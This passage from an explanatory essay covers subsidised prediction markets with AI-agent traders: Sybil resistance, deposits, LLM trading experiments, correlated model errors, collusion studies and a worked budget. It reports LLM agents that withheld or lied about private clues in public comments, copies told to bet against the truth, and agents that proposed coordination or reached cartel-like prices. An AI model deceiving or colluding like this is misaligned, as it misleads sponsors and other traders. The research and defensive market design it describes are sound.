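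Each extra factor of ten therefore adds about 21 questions. This is why the information lost from each honest newcomer is at most on the order of log(n/c), as Resnick and Sami report in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*. The loss is limited because an agent that keeps improving forecasts eventually gets full influence.

A delay of 21 questions might be acceptable when questions resolve every day, but it would be a serious problem for replication studies. If a funder opened 50 markets at once, every newcomer would have a balance of 0.1 in all of them until the first laboratory reported.

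A cleverer formula can't do much better. Resnick and Sami (2008) proved in *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* that any system with the same protection must, in the worst case, discard information on the order of log(n/c) from each honest participant. Their proof uses attackers that guess at random. A simplified version shows why. If 1,000 identities guess on even-odds questions, about one will get the first 10 right. With a million, about one will get the first 20 right. A sponsor that gives full influence to any identity with a perfect record therefore has to wait for a longer record when there might be more guessers, and an honest expert has to wait just as long to gain influence.

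Therefore, no useful system of this kind can withstand an unlimited number of free identities. As the number of identities n grows, a newcomer's starting influence shrinks towards zero, and eventually no one's forecasts have any effect.

The problem is harder still when the sponsor rarely sees the same agents twice, and easier when agents return for a long series of similar questions. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) studies large communities in which users decide whether to deal with one another and may never meet the same person again. Its protocol lets honest users do almost as well as if they had dealt only with each other, even if most of the community is dishonest. But the damage from each dishonest user can keep growing, at most in proportion to k^(2/3), where k is the average number of interactions per user. With eight times as many interactions,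 the bound on the damage is four times as high. Christiano also proved that no protocol can keep the growth below k^(1/2) in the worst case. The protocol assumes that the system can verify identities.

### Damage that the limit misses

The Influence Limiter penalizes an identity only for the immediate change it makes to the forecast. Suppose the saboteur moves the forecast on the first question from 50% to 46%. An established agent takes this as evidence for "no" and lowers the forecast to 40%. If the answer turns out to be "yes", the squared error is 0.11 higher than it would have been at 50%. That is more than the 0.1 that one identity should be able to cause, and most of the penalty falls on the established agent.

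The operator can then use a second identity to move the forecast back up. That identity earns balance at the established agent's expense, so the operator can gain influence without improving any forecast.

Resnick and Sami acknowledge this gap and think it is more serious for recommender systems than for markets. A recommender system applies a known formula to ratings, so an attacker can work out in advance how it will respond, whereas human traders are difficult to mislead. AI agents may be more like the formula than like human traders, at least if an attacker can run the same model and test how it reacts.

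The limit also weights damage on all questions equally. The honest agent in the table has full influence after getting 11 questions right in a row. A patient attacker could do the same on minor questions, then use its influence on the one that decides a large grant. The guarantee would still hold because the attacker's earlier improvements would offset the damage, but those improvements would matter little to the funder. The funder could weight each question's error by the money at stake, so that success on minor questions would give an agent little influence over important ones.

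### Making each identity cost something

The sponsor can't let operators create unlimited identities for free, so it has to make identities expensive or at least limit their number. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna point out that most economic theory implicitly assumes a second identity is infinitely expensive, while research on fake names in auctions largely assumes it is free. They allow any cost in between.

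A deposit of the agent's own money works best with an LMSR. An agent loses b dollars for each nat by which its trade worsens the forecast's logarithmic score. Accounts with D dollars between them can therefore do at most D/b nats of net damage, however the operator divides the money. The 17 accounts with free credits had $170 between them and b was $100, so they could do up to 1.7 nats of damage.

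By the same calculation, a funder with b at $100 could give each of 1,000 free accounts only one cent to keep their total damage below 0.1 nats. As in the Influence Limiter, a newcomer could increase that cent by forecasting accurately. The 0.1-nat limit covers only immediate damage.

A deposit that the sponsor returns costs an operator little. If the operator could earn 10% a year elsewhere, locking up $10 in each of 17 accounts for a year costs it $17. The deposit protects the forecast because the agent can lose it by trading. If the sponsor only held it as proof of good faith and gave agents separate credits to trade with, an operator with $1,000 to gain would pay the $17.

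A sponsor could also share rewards in proportion to deposits instead of paying per account. This removes any reason to split a deposit across accounts, but it favours whoever has the most money. If one operator deposits $1,000 and ten others deposit $10 each, the first gets 91% of the reward even if it knows nothing. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna add that operators may be able to borrow money to increase their share.

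A fee on each account, kept by the sponsor, can stop operators from splitting into several accounts, but it takes a lot from honest participants. In the example with a $10 reward and three other identities, a second account earns an operator an extra $1.50. A $1.50 fee removes that incentive but leaves an honest operator with $1.00 of its $2.50 share. With 19 other identities, the fee has to take about 45 cents of an honest operator's 50-cent share.

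Without a fee, the sponsor would have to reduce the reward as more identities appear. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna prove that if identities may cost nothing, the most the sponsor can safely pay n identities in total is nR/2^(n−1), where R is the full reward. Each extra identity halves the payment to every identity, so an operator gains nothing by adding a second identity and receives less in total if it adds a third. With R at $10, three identities would share $7.50, but ten would share 20 cents. The result applies to sponsors that pay every identity the same amount, based only on the number of identities. It is a strong reason not to pay for participation.

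Identity checks aim to stop an operator from opening a second account. In *DSybil*, Yu, Shi and colleagues list the weaknesses of the usual methods. Asking for a passport or credit card raises privacy concerns and drives users away, and text-message codes fail if attackers can get cheap phone accounts. An attacker can copy puzzles meant for humans onto its own website and have visitors solve them. Those puzzles would also exclude the AI agents that a funder wants to take part.

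Documents are also easy to steal. Torpey (2026) reports in *Polymarket Bug Reportedly Let Identity Thieves Into Existing Accounts* that 153 million driver's licences went on sale after a breach at an identity verification company. Torpey also describes a July attack on nearly 500 users of Polymarket's American exchange. People who tried to open new accounts with a trader's stolen details reportedly gained access to that trader's existing account and its linked bank accounts and cards. An identity check can therefore create a new target for thieves. Even when it works, it can't stop two verified people from agreeing to trade together.

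The check doesn't have to be perfect, because the harm grows slowly with the number of fakes. DSybil, Yu and colleagues' system for recommending news stories and files, learns from experience which voters to trust. It stops raising any voter's trust score once a user is getting enough help from trusted voters, which makes it harder for fake identities to gain trust by copying honest ones. The number of bad recommendations grows only with the logarithm of the number of fake voters on any one item.

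Yu and colleagues tested DSybil on a year of data from the news site Digg. Even with 10 billion fake voters per item and an average of 1,239 honest ones, only about 12% of recommendations were bad. If the user had been on the system for a month before the attack, the figure fell to about 4%. DSybil still needs some limit on the number of fakes, so when an item gets too many votes, every voter has to do a minute of computation each week. Maintaining 10 billion fake voters would then take about a million computers.

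The funder probably needs something much simpler, because it can ask for deposits and expects perhaps dozens of operators. It should verify each operator rather than each agent, and let operators register any number of agents under one name. In an LMSR without free credits, the extra agents cost the funder nothing, and an honest operator has no reason to hide them. Other traders can then see when twenty accounts that agree belong to the same operator.

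## How AI agents behave as traders

The theory behind a subsidised market assumes that agents try to maximise their profit, can work out what other agents' trades reveal, and don't all know the same things. Two experiments from 2026 show how far language models meet these assumptions. Both used an LMSR with b set to 100, one in pounds and the other in dollars.

### Three agents, three clues

Galanis gave three agents £1,000 each to trade on whether a company's profit would exceed 1 million. The answer depended on three yes/no clues, such as whether sales in country A would exceed 1 million. Each clue had an independent 50% chance of being "yes". Every agent knew how the clues determined the answer but saw only some of the clues. They traded in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds, so each agent had one, two or three turns.

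He ran 1,772 of these markets in January 2026 with eight models, ranging from a 4-billion-parameter model to GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Eight of the twelve teams each had three copies of a single model, and the other four mixed models. The prompts listed how far various trades would move the price, so that poor arithmetic wouldn't distort the results.

| Structure | Clues each agent sees | The contract pays if | Actual clues | Median closing price of the right answer |
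|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One | At least two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | Almost 100% |
| Medium | One | All three are yes | Yes, yes, no | Almost 100% |
| Hard | One | All three are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 73% |
| Hardest | Two | Exactly two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 50% |

All four contracts are separable, so in theory the price should reach the right answer every time. In the easy structure, the first agent sees a "yes" and moves the price to 75%, the chance that at least one of the other two clues is also "yes". The second agent can tell from this price that the first saw a "yes". It also has a "yes", so it knows the contract will pay and moves the price almost to 100%.

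In the hard structure, the first agent should move the price to 25% and the second to 50%. The third can move it to the correct answer only if it works out both of the other clues from those two moves. The medium structure is easier because the third agent's clue is "no", which determines the answer whatever the others have done.

Some markets were far less accurate than the median. Even in the medium structure, 15% of markets closed more than 90 percentage points from the truth.

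### When an unchanged price is the clue

In the hardest structure, each agent sees two of the three clues. The first sees B and C, the second sees A and C, and the third sees A and B. All three clues are "yes", so the contract, which needs exactly two, will pay nothing. The agents can work this out as follows:

1. The first agent sees two "yes" clues. The contract pays if A is "no" and doesn't pay if A is "yes", so the agent sets the price at 50%.
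2. The others can now rule out the possibility that B and C are both "no". The first agent would then have known that the contract couldn't pay, and would have moved the price to zero.
3. The second agent also sees two "yes" clues, so it leaves the price at 50%.
4. The third agent asks what the second would have done if C were "no". B would then have to be "yes", because they can't both be "no". The second agent can see A, so it would have known all three clues and moved the price to 0% or 100%. It did neither, so C must be "yes", and the third agent moves the price to zero.

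The last step depends on noticing that another agent did not trade. This is a version of a well-known logic puzzle about people who can see everyone's hat except their own. When Galanis asked the models about the puzzle separately, they described it fairly accurately, but none seems to have recognised it while trading. People also find this sort of reasoning difficult. Galanis cites Kneeland's estimate that only 22% of people in an experiment could manage four steps of it.

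A funder's question is unlikely to take exactly this form, but a milder version is common in an LMSR. An agent that has seen the replication results and agrees with a price of 90% has no reason to trade. Unless the other agents know it has seen the results, they don't learn that the price is right.

### Talking, planning and feedback

Galanis also tested whether public comments, extra rounds of trading or different opening prices improved accuracy. Comments made no detectable difference, although the experiment was large enough to detect a fairly small one. Extra rounds didn't help either. Opening at 30%, 50% or 70% had no clear effect on average, so there is no sign here that a sponsor harms the forecast by opening at its own best guess. But this result is the least precise, and in the hardest structure, the worst markets did even worse when they opened closer to the truth.

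The agents were prompted to maximise profit either in the current round or over all their rounds. The choice of prompt made no difference to accuracy. The theory predicts this result for agents that plan well, but it would also occur if the agents couldn't plan at all.

To tell these apart, he compared the agents' public comments with the private notes they wrote to themselves. The notes averaged 83.5 words and the comments 40, but this is weak evidence of secrecy because a comment can be short for many reasons. He therefore used Gemini 3 Flash to classify whether each comment revealed the agent's clue, withheld it or lied about it. Agents withheld or lied more when the structure was more complex.

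The timing of honest comments suggests that the agents weren't following a plan. They revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the possible market lengths given in the prompt. But they did this in rounds 3 and 6 even when the market had nine rounds and the agent would trade again. The first two agents never became noticeably more open on their own last turns. It was always the third agent's turn in rounds 3, 6 and 9, so its position could partly explain the pattern. But an agent planning ahead would have withheld its clue in round 6 of 9.

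In the easy and medium structures, the more capable teams moved the price almost exactly as short-sighted, honest traders would. This is partly good news for a sponsor because, according to the theory of strategic trading, agents with separate clues may hide them until their last turn. Their behavior may change if operators train agents specifically to trade.

In another 1,728 markets, agents first read a summary of the earlier results. Accuracy didn't improve, which isn't very surprising, because the summary listed the conditions associated with accuracy and profit but gave no guidance on how to reason about the clues. Reading it did make the agents more secretive, with the odds of a comment falling into a less honest category about 2.4 times as high. The agents also read in the summary that comments had no effect on accuracy, which may have made honesty seem pointless.

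### Agents that paid the sponsor

If the agents had reasoned perfectly, each would have earned an average of £25 per market, and the market maker would have lost £75. In the January markets, they instead lost an average of £46 each, so the market maker gained about £138. The sponsor therefore made money, but many of the forecasts were bad. The third agent made about £20 on average, while the first lost £58 and the second £100. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model that made a profit.

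*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar weakness in double auctions, where prices converged less well to the competitive level when the traders were language models than when they were people. In both cases the prompt told the agents to maximise profit, and they may simply have been bad at it.

There is some evidence that models can choose sensible stakes. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had three models predict whether six others would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly. In some runs they also bet imaginary coins on their predictions. Bets of at least 40,000 coins were right 99% of the time, and bets of up to 1,000 coins were right 74% of the time. Betting raised overall accuracy from 79.1% to 81.5%, but with nine runs in each condition, the difference could easily be chance. The coins had no value, so this doesn't show that a larger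 real prize would make a model think harder.

A real prize mainly affects an agent's operator, who chooses the model, pays for its computing and can withdraw it. None of the agents in these experiments had an operator who could do any of this in response to profits.

### What stronger models changed

In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In this table, "right" means the closing price was within 10 percentage points of the truth, "wrong" means it was more than 90 points away, and "near 50%" means it was between 40% and 60%.

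| Structure | Right, January | Right, April | Wrong, January | Wrong, April | Near 50%, January | Near 50%, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 69% | 81% | 6% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Medium | 69% | 100% | 15% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Hard | 44% | 51% | 26% | 19% | 8% | 8% |
| Hardest | 19% | 17% | 30% | 10% | 38% | 66% |

The stronger models did better in the first three structures. In the hardest one, they found the right answer no more often, but they mostly stopped making confident mistakes and left the price near 50%. Similarly, in the January results, more capable teams had a lower average error because fewer of their markets were badly wrong, while the typical market was about equally accurate at every level of capability.

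A funder would much prefer a 50% forecast to a confident mistake. The funder pays nothing for a market that opens and closes at 50%, but also learns nothing from it. The April test used only four teams, and models released since then may do better.

### Ten copies of one model

The agents in these markets saw different clues. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues tested agents that had no private information. They ran ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on 50 questions about common misconceptions, each with one true and one false answer. Every copy started with $100 and carried its winnings and losses from one question to the next.

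The copies tended to get the same questions wrong. The correlation between their errors was 0.70, where 0 would mean that their errors had nothing to do with each other and 1 that they were identical. To show what this does to a crowd, Begin and colleagues calculate the effective number of forecasters:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors. The formula comes from averaging. If each forecast has an error variance of σ², the average of N independent forecasts has a variance of σ²/N. When every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is instead σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N, which equals σ²/N_eff.

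With ten agents and a correlation ρ of 0.70, the effective number of independent forecasters, N_eff, is 10/7.3, or about 1.4. Adding more copies hardly helps, because N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.43 here.

The formula is only an approximation for a market, where agents with more money count for more. But the measured accuracy agrees with it:

| Copies trading | Accuracy | Effective number of forecasters |
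|---|---|---|
| 1, with no market | 70.2% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 67.6% | 1.41 |
| 10 | 68.0% | 1.45 |
| 20 | 66.0% | 1.43 |
| 40 | 69.6% | 1.48 |

The differences in accuracy are within the margins of error, so the market was no better than a single copy but not clearly worse. The agents could all see the current price, which might have made them agree more. That can't be the whole explanation, because copies of the same model had an error correlation of 0.59 when they answered alone.

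### Different models and different training

Across four families of small models, the average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. If ten agents all run different models, a correlation of 0.40 gives an effective number of about 2.2 forecasters. If five agents run one model and five run another, 20 of the 45 pairs share a model, so the average correlation rises to about 0.52 and the effective number of forecasters falls to about 1.7.

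Giving ten copies of a model different roles, such as sceptic or specialist, lowered the correlation between them from 0.60 to 0.44, with no sign of lower accuracy. An operator only has to write ten prompts to do this. But at a correlation of 0.44, even an unlimited number of copies is equivalent to only 2.3 independent forecasters.

Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a stage of training in which a model learns to favour the better-rated of two answers. They compared models from just before and just after this stage. In the Tulu 3 family, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 for one with 70 billion. In another pair of models it rose from 0.18 to 0.64, but that rise is harder to interpret because the earlier model was right only 54% of the time, and copies of a model that is nearly guessing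 will make different mistakes.

The same training raised the larger Tulu model's accuracy from 68% to 78%, so a sponsor shouldn't prefer agents without that training. Low correlation has no value in itself. Making Llama's answers much more random lowered the correlation to 0.21, but it also lowered accuracy to 62%.

Separate information probably matters more than separate models. Three of the four teams that Galanis tested in April were copies of one model, yet 81% of the teams' easy markets, taken together, ended close to the right answer. The copies could add to one another's knowledge because each had a different clue. In older research, markets produced efficient results from very simple traders, but the review *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* notes that this argument assumes the traders' errors are independent.

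### Markets with malicious copies

Begin and colleagues also told some of the ten copies to identify the true answer and bet against it. They compared the market with a debate, in which copies read one another's arguments before answering. In the debate, the malicious copies argued for the answer they thought was false.

| Honest copies | Malicious copies | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
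| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate was more accurate when at least half the copies were honest, and the market was more accurate when most were malicious. One likely reason is that a debater can make false arguments without penalty, whereas a malicious trader that keeps losing has less to bet with on later questions. But an accuracy of 59.6% offers a sponsor little reassurance, since a coin toss would give 50%.

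In a further test, the researchers programmed malicious copies to skip a trade when the price of the true answer was already above 65%. With eight malicious copies, accuracy rose from 55% to 77%. The paper says attackers deter themselves because overturning a confident price costs more. But the test doesn't show that attackers would choose to skip these trades, since the copies were programmed to do so. An agent with a $1,000 grant at stake could keep trading at those prices and accept the loss.

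The way the copies traded limits these results further. If a copy was 95% sure of an answer priced at 50%, it spent 45% of its money. With $100, that moved the price to 68%, whereas an agent maximising its expected profit would have spent the whole $100 and moved the price to 82%. If the price was higher than a copy's confidence, the copy did nothing, although it could have expected to profit by betting the other way. The copies also claimed to be 90–100% confident almost regardless of how often they were right.

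The correlations are more reliable than the market results because the researchers also found them in copies that answered alone. They measured them in models with at most 70 billion parameters, using questions with two possible answers, many of which were designed to catch common misconceptions. Forecasts of real events might be less correlated, or more correlated if every agent reads the same news.

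### Do AI traders learn to collude?

Agents with similar software might also learn to compete less. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, using a repeated version of Kyle's market, where informed traders profit by hiding their orders among those of uninformed traders. Their traders used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates what each possible order earns, usually places the order with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another.

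The traders knew the asset's value but learned to place cautious orders. Prices reflected less of what they knew, and the traders earned more than they would have by competing. They couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

Dou and colleagues found two reasons why the algorithms traded cautiously. When there was little random trading and many investors ignored information, the algorithms learned to punish aggressive trading. If the price moved unusually far, they all traded aggressively for a while, which reduced everyone's profit. In other conditions, the caution came from a learning error. An aggressive order can lose a lot through bad luck, and the algorithm then stops using it, even if it was a good choice. Good luck causes less error because the algorithm keeps using the order until its average result is clear.

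Brown (2025) argues in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that these traders did not collude, because collusion requires a secret agreement and they had none. The objection is fair for traders that are cautious by mistake, but the price is equally uninformative whether or not we call their behavior collusion.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, October 2026) directly tests whether traders enforce a cartel. Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to be more aggressive for one round, and checked whether its rival responded. In their two-trader market, a cartel would order about a quarter less than competing traders and earn an eighth more.

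Their Q-learning traders went 86% of the way from competition to the cartel outcome, but when one trader became aggressive, its rival never responded and the aggressive trader gained. A version that optimized only for the current round, and so couldn't be deterred by later punishment, traded even more cautiously. This supports the view that the learning mistake explains the caution. When random trading was low, the rival did respond weakly, but aggression was still profitable.

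None of the language models punished aggressive trading unless the prompt told them to. Some appeared to be colluding because they ordered about the same amount however deep the market was. One model looked very competitive in a shallow market but traded less than a cartel would in a deep one. GPT-5.5, with reasoning turned on, traded at almost exactly the competitive level in both. When Tran and Yu let traders exchange messages, one model proposed coordinating in about 80% of its messages, but still didn't respond when a partner stopped cooperating.

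AI agents that set prices for goods have come closer to real collusion. GPT-5.2 matched a rival's price cut, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. In a pilot for *Sticky Collusion* (2026), pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents settled near the monopoly price in three of five markets. They stayed there in all 30 later rounds when the pair remained the same, but in only nine of 30 after one agent was replaced. Replacing an agent didn't solve the problem, because the new agents started with even higher prices.

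Informed agents have less reason to form a cartel in an LMSR than in Kyle's market, because their best final trade moves the price to what they jointly believe, regardless of earlier trades. Cooperating could save them from paying for the same research several times, which wouldn't hurt the sponsor. Collusion is a greater danger over a long series of questions, because a sponsor that raises b whenever its forecasts look poor gives operators a reason to do little research until b rises.

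### Which failures a larger subsidy could repair

A larger subsidy can attract and keep capable operators. The agents Galanis tested had to keep trading even when they lost, but real operators would withdraw the weak ones. That should improve the forecast, but it would also remove the mistakes that capable agents profit from. Three agents that reason perfectly earn £25 each per market when b is £100. If each costs £30 to run, b has to rise to at least £120 for them to break even.

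Raising b is a poor way to fix faulty reasoning about other agents. In the hardest structure, the third agent could already have earned £69.31 by moving the price from 50% to the right answer. A larger prize might persuade an operator to use a stronger model, but the stronger models in the April test did no better on this problem. If the sponsor knows which clues matter, it could instead run one market on each. Two agents know each clue, so nobody has to infer anything, and the sponsor can work out the answer itself. Three markets with b at £100 would cost up to £207.94, but with b at £33.33 they would cost no more than the original £69.31.

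Whether the existing subsidy is enough to correct correlated errors depends on what is wrong with the price. Suppose copies of one model push every price to 90% but are right only 70% of the time. With b at $100, an agent that knows only this track record can expect to earn $15.37 per question by moving the price back to 70%. The existing subsidy may therefore be enough to correct overconfidence.

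The copies would still be wrong about the same 30% of questions, and finding out which ones takes information their model lacks. At a price of 70%, learning the true answer to a question is worth 0.611 nats, so if an operator can buy that answer for $20, the sponsor needs a b of at least $32.74 to cover the purchase. The money is well spent if it attracts someone with different data rather than more copies.

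More subsidy makes the market's forecast worse if agents ignore the market's depth, as some of the models did in the tests by Tran and Yu. An agent that always buys 100 contracts moves the price from 50% to 73% when b is $100, but only to 52.5% when b is $1,000. The sponsor can avoid this by asking each agent for a probability and letting the market maker calculate the trade.

A larger b also does not help an agent that has become cautious through bad luck. Suppose an agent rightly believes that a study has a 90% chance of replicating, and moves the price from 50% to 90%. This trade is profitable on average but loses money one time in ten. If the agent's algorithm abandons a trade after one large loss, it has a 65% chance of doing so within ten such questions. Doubling b doubles both the gains and the loss, so the agent is just as likely to abandon the profitable trade.

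## A worked budget and the checks that show it failing

Suppose the funder wants to forecast whether each of 200 published studies will replicate, using one yes/no question per study. Fifty AI agents want to trade, and the funder doesn't know their operators. An agent can reanalyse a study for about $1. The funder runs a separate LMSR for each question, opens it at 50% and sets b at $50.

### The budget before anyone attacks

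With b = $50, the funder can lose at most b ln 2, or $34.66, on each question, and $6,931 on all 200. Its average loss is b times the information that trading adds to the price. If trading adds 0.3 nats a question, the expected subsidy is 200 × $50 × 0.3, or $3,000. Trading would add that much if, for example, every market closed at about 87% or 13% and the favoured outcome happened 87% of the time.

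At this b, the first agent to trade on a verdict that is right two times in three expects to earn $2.83 for $1 of work. Two operators could buy the same verdict and still profit on average, but three could not. If agents had an endless supply of independent verdicts, they would keep buying until the price reached 94% or 6%, and the funder would pay an average of $23.47 a question, or $4,694 in all. The estimate of 0.3 nats assumes that independent evidence runs out sooner, which seems likely when most agents read the same papers.

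The $3,000 also limits how much research the agents can afford between them. If all 50 reanalysed all 200 studies, they would spend $10,000. Most agents should therefore skip most questions.

If the funder ran the reanalysis itself and opened each market at 67% or 33%, it would spend $200 and reduce the expected subsidy by $566, but its worst-case loss would rise to $10,986. A funder with only $7,000 to risk has to open each market at 50%.

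### Sorting the questions by what a false price is worth

A b of $50 gives little protection against manipulation. An attacker expects to lose only $18.40 by pushing the price from a justified 90% to 50%, and only $4.11 by pushing it from a justified 70% to 50%.

Before trading opens, the funder should therefore write down what it will do at different prices, who would gain from a false one, and how much. Suppose it finds the following, measuring each attack as a push from 90% to 50%:

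| Value of a false price to someone | Questions | What the funder does | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $18 | 160 | Keeps b at $50 | $5,545 |
| Up to $100, and few agents are watching | 10 | Raises b to $275 | $1,906 |
| Up to $1,100, and agents undo a push within ten minutes | 20 | Keeps b at $50 and closes at a random moment in a ten-hour window | $693 |
| More than $1,100, or an agent could change the result | 10 | Runs no market | $0 |

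The random close lets b deter attacks worth up to $1,104 instead of $18.40, because each push has only a 1 in 60 chance of counting. It costs the funder nothing, whereas raising b makes a false price more expensive to correct. Honest agents need $443 to bring the price back from 50% to 90% when b is $275, compared with $80 when b is $50.

To deter a single push for a $50,000 grant, the funder would need a b of about $136,000 and a reserve of $94,000. It would do better to hire a named team to reanalyse that study. It should also avoid cutoffs on the other questions, because when b is $50, an attacker can push a forecast from 90% to 85% for only 54 cents.

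After this sorting, the funder has 190 markets. If trading still adds 0.3 nats to each, the expected subsidy is $3,525 and the worst-case loss is $8,144.

### Entry rules and the rest of the bill

The funder asks each of the 50 operators to deposit $100 of its own money and gives nobody free trading credits. It opens the 200 questions in ten batches over a year because the deposits can't cover them all at once. Moving one question's price from 50% to 94% ties up at least $107, so moving all 200 would tie up at least $21,400, but the deposits total only $5,000. A batch of 20 needs about $2,140.

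Locked deposits can keep cautious agents away. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) used GPT-5.2 agents that could either trade or put their money elsewhere. In pilot runs, risk-averse agents rarely traded, so the researcher dropped them from the experiment. According to Shabashev, in mid-2025 Polymarket began paying 4% a year on positions in some long-running political markets. At that rate, interest on the funder's $5,000 of deposits would cost $200 a year.

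The funder should expect some operators to leave anyway. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites a 57-day test in which six leading models traded with real money. All six lost between 16% and 30.8% of their stakes on Kalshi, although the average loss on Polymarket was only 1.1%.

Metaculus charges no entry fee for its bot forecasting tournaments. It disqualifies anyone who enters twice and can ask winners for proof of identity before paying them. To protect a market from manipulators, the funder has to check operators when they enter. Checking only the winners is cheap, but it wouldn't be enough, because a manipulator expects to lose money and may never collect any.

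Metaculus also uses donations from AI companies to help bot makers pay for models and searches, according to its announcement of the summer 2026 tournament (Metaculus (2026)). The funder could safely copy this because an agent can't use model credits to move a price.

The last entry rule requires operators to disclose which model their agents run. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* goes further and requires bot makers to share their code or a description of it, and to let a staff member inspect the code. Disclosure helps the funder see when it has 30 copies of one model, but it helps less in predicting which different models will make the same mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Their average errors on each question correlated at about 0.6 to 0.7 after allowing for extreme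 values, and models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than the rest.

Disclosure can still help the funder decide whom to recruit. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tried every permitted way of drawing five forecasts from five models, using 113 Metaculus questions. The best team included Grok 4, which was only third in accuracy alone. Removing it lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, while removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 because each could largely replace the other. The paper gives no margins of error, so the order of these effects is more reliable than their sizes.

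Here is the whole budget, assuming $10 for each identity check and 15 minutes of staff time, at $40 an hour, to settle each question:

| Item | Expected cost | Most it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy for 190 markets | $3,525 | $8,144 |
| Sealed reports, at up to two cents each | $152 | $190 |
| Test trades | $63 | $231 |
| Interest on deposits | $200 | $200 |
| Identity checks | $500 | $500 |
| Resolution | $1,900 | $1,900 |
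| Total | $6,340 | $11,165 |

The money for sealed reports and test trades goes to checking the market. Resolution costs more than half as much as the subsidy, and the funder can't easily automate it. Metaculus automatically creates and settles the questions in its small MiniBench contests from public sources such as economic statistics and Google Trends, but no such source reports whether a psychology study has replicated. The funder could ask several language models to read each laboratory's report. However, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that the limit on what correlated forecasters can add also applies to judges, so agreement among the models would be weaker evidence than it looks.

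Legal advice could easily cost more than everything in the table. In August 2026, staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American prediction markets, issued an advisory on exchanges' incentive programmes. Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues (2026), in *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets*, read it as a sign of closer scrutiny. The advisory concerns regulated exchanges, but a funder that takes strangers' deposits and pays them according to outcomes should ask a lawyer whether it is running such an exchange.

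### Is the subsidy buying information?

The funder's losses are the easiest to check. In the original plan, with 200 markets and b at $50, the total loss would usually fall between about $2,100 and $3,900 if the average gain were 0.3 nats and the studies succeeded or failed independently. A loss near zero would mean that prices barely moved or were often wrong. A profit would be worse, because it would mean that trading had made the forecasts less accurate than the opening prices.

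The funder can find out sooner by including questions whose answers it already knows. Suppose 20 of the ordinary questions are about replications that laboratories have finished but not published. Subsidizing these 20 costs about $300. If their prices close at 87% or 13% and are well calibrated, the market should favour the wrong outcome in about three of them. Six or more mistakes would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. Agents mustn't be able to tell which questions these are, and nobody who knows the answers should trade.

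Old questions with public answers would make a much weaker test, because the models may remember what happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three models on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. On 27% of them, all three models were right and more than 95% confident, so Spiro flagged those questions as probably leaked. Without them, the best model's average squared error rose from 0.161 to 0.212. Remembered answers can improve a score, but this rise exaggerates the effect because the filter removes only questions that the models got right.

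### How quickly do agents undo a push?

The random closing rule relies on agents correcting a false price within ten minutes. The funder can test this by making small random trades, as Rasooly and Rozzi did on Manifold. It might move 20 prices up or down by five points and another ten by 20 points, then measure how long the other agents take to reverse each change.

With b at $50, a five-point push from a justified 50% costs the funder about 25 cents on average, and a 20-point push from 90% costs $5.82. Whoever corrects the price earns that money. Agents may reasonably ignore 25 cents, so the funder needs the larger pushes to test how they would respond to a serious attack. If the larger pushes last an hour instead of ten minutes, the closing rule deters attacks worth up to $184 instead of $1,104. The funder then has to lengthen the window, raise b or stop using the market for those decisions.

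Thirty pushes are enough to time a correction over minutes, but not to measure how much of a push remains after a week, when news will have moved many of the prices. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi calculated that they needed 849 markets for a 90% chance of detecting a three-point gap after a week. In their follow-up, they cut the push from five points to four because their paper was already circulating and traders might have recognised the pattern. The funder should also vary the size of its pushes, say in the rules that it will make test trades, and never make one just before recording a price it intends to use.

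### Are there really fifty opinions?

To see how much the agents' errors overlap, the funder can require a sealed report of what each agent believes on every question before trading opens. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's *Foresight Arena* seals forecasts with a cryptographic commitment. Each agent submits a code calculated from its forecast and a secret number, then reveals both after the deadline so that anyone can verify the code. The funder pays up to two cents a report under the Brier score and keeps the reports secret until the market closes, so an agent can't use them to mislead the others.

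As a first test, the funder can count how many agents were on the wrong side of 50% for each question. If their errors are independent, the count should rarely be close to zero or 50. If it often is, the 50 agents may be worth no more than the ten copies in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, and the funder should look for an operator with different data before raising b.

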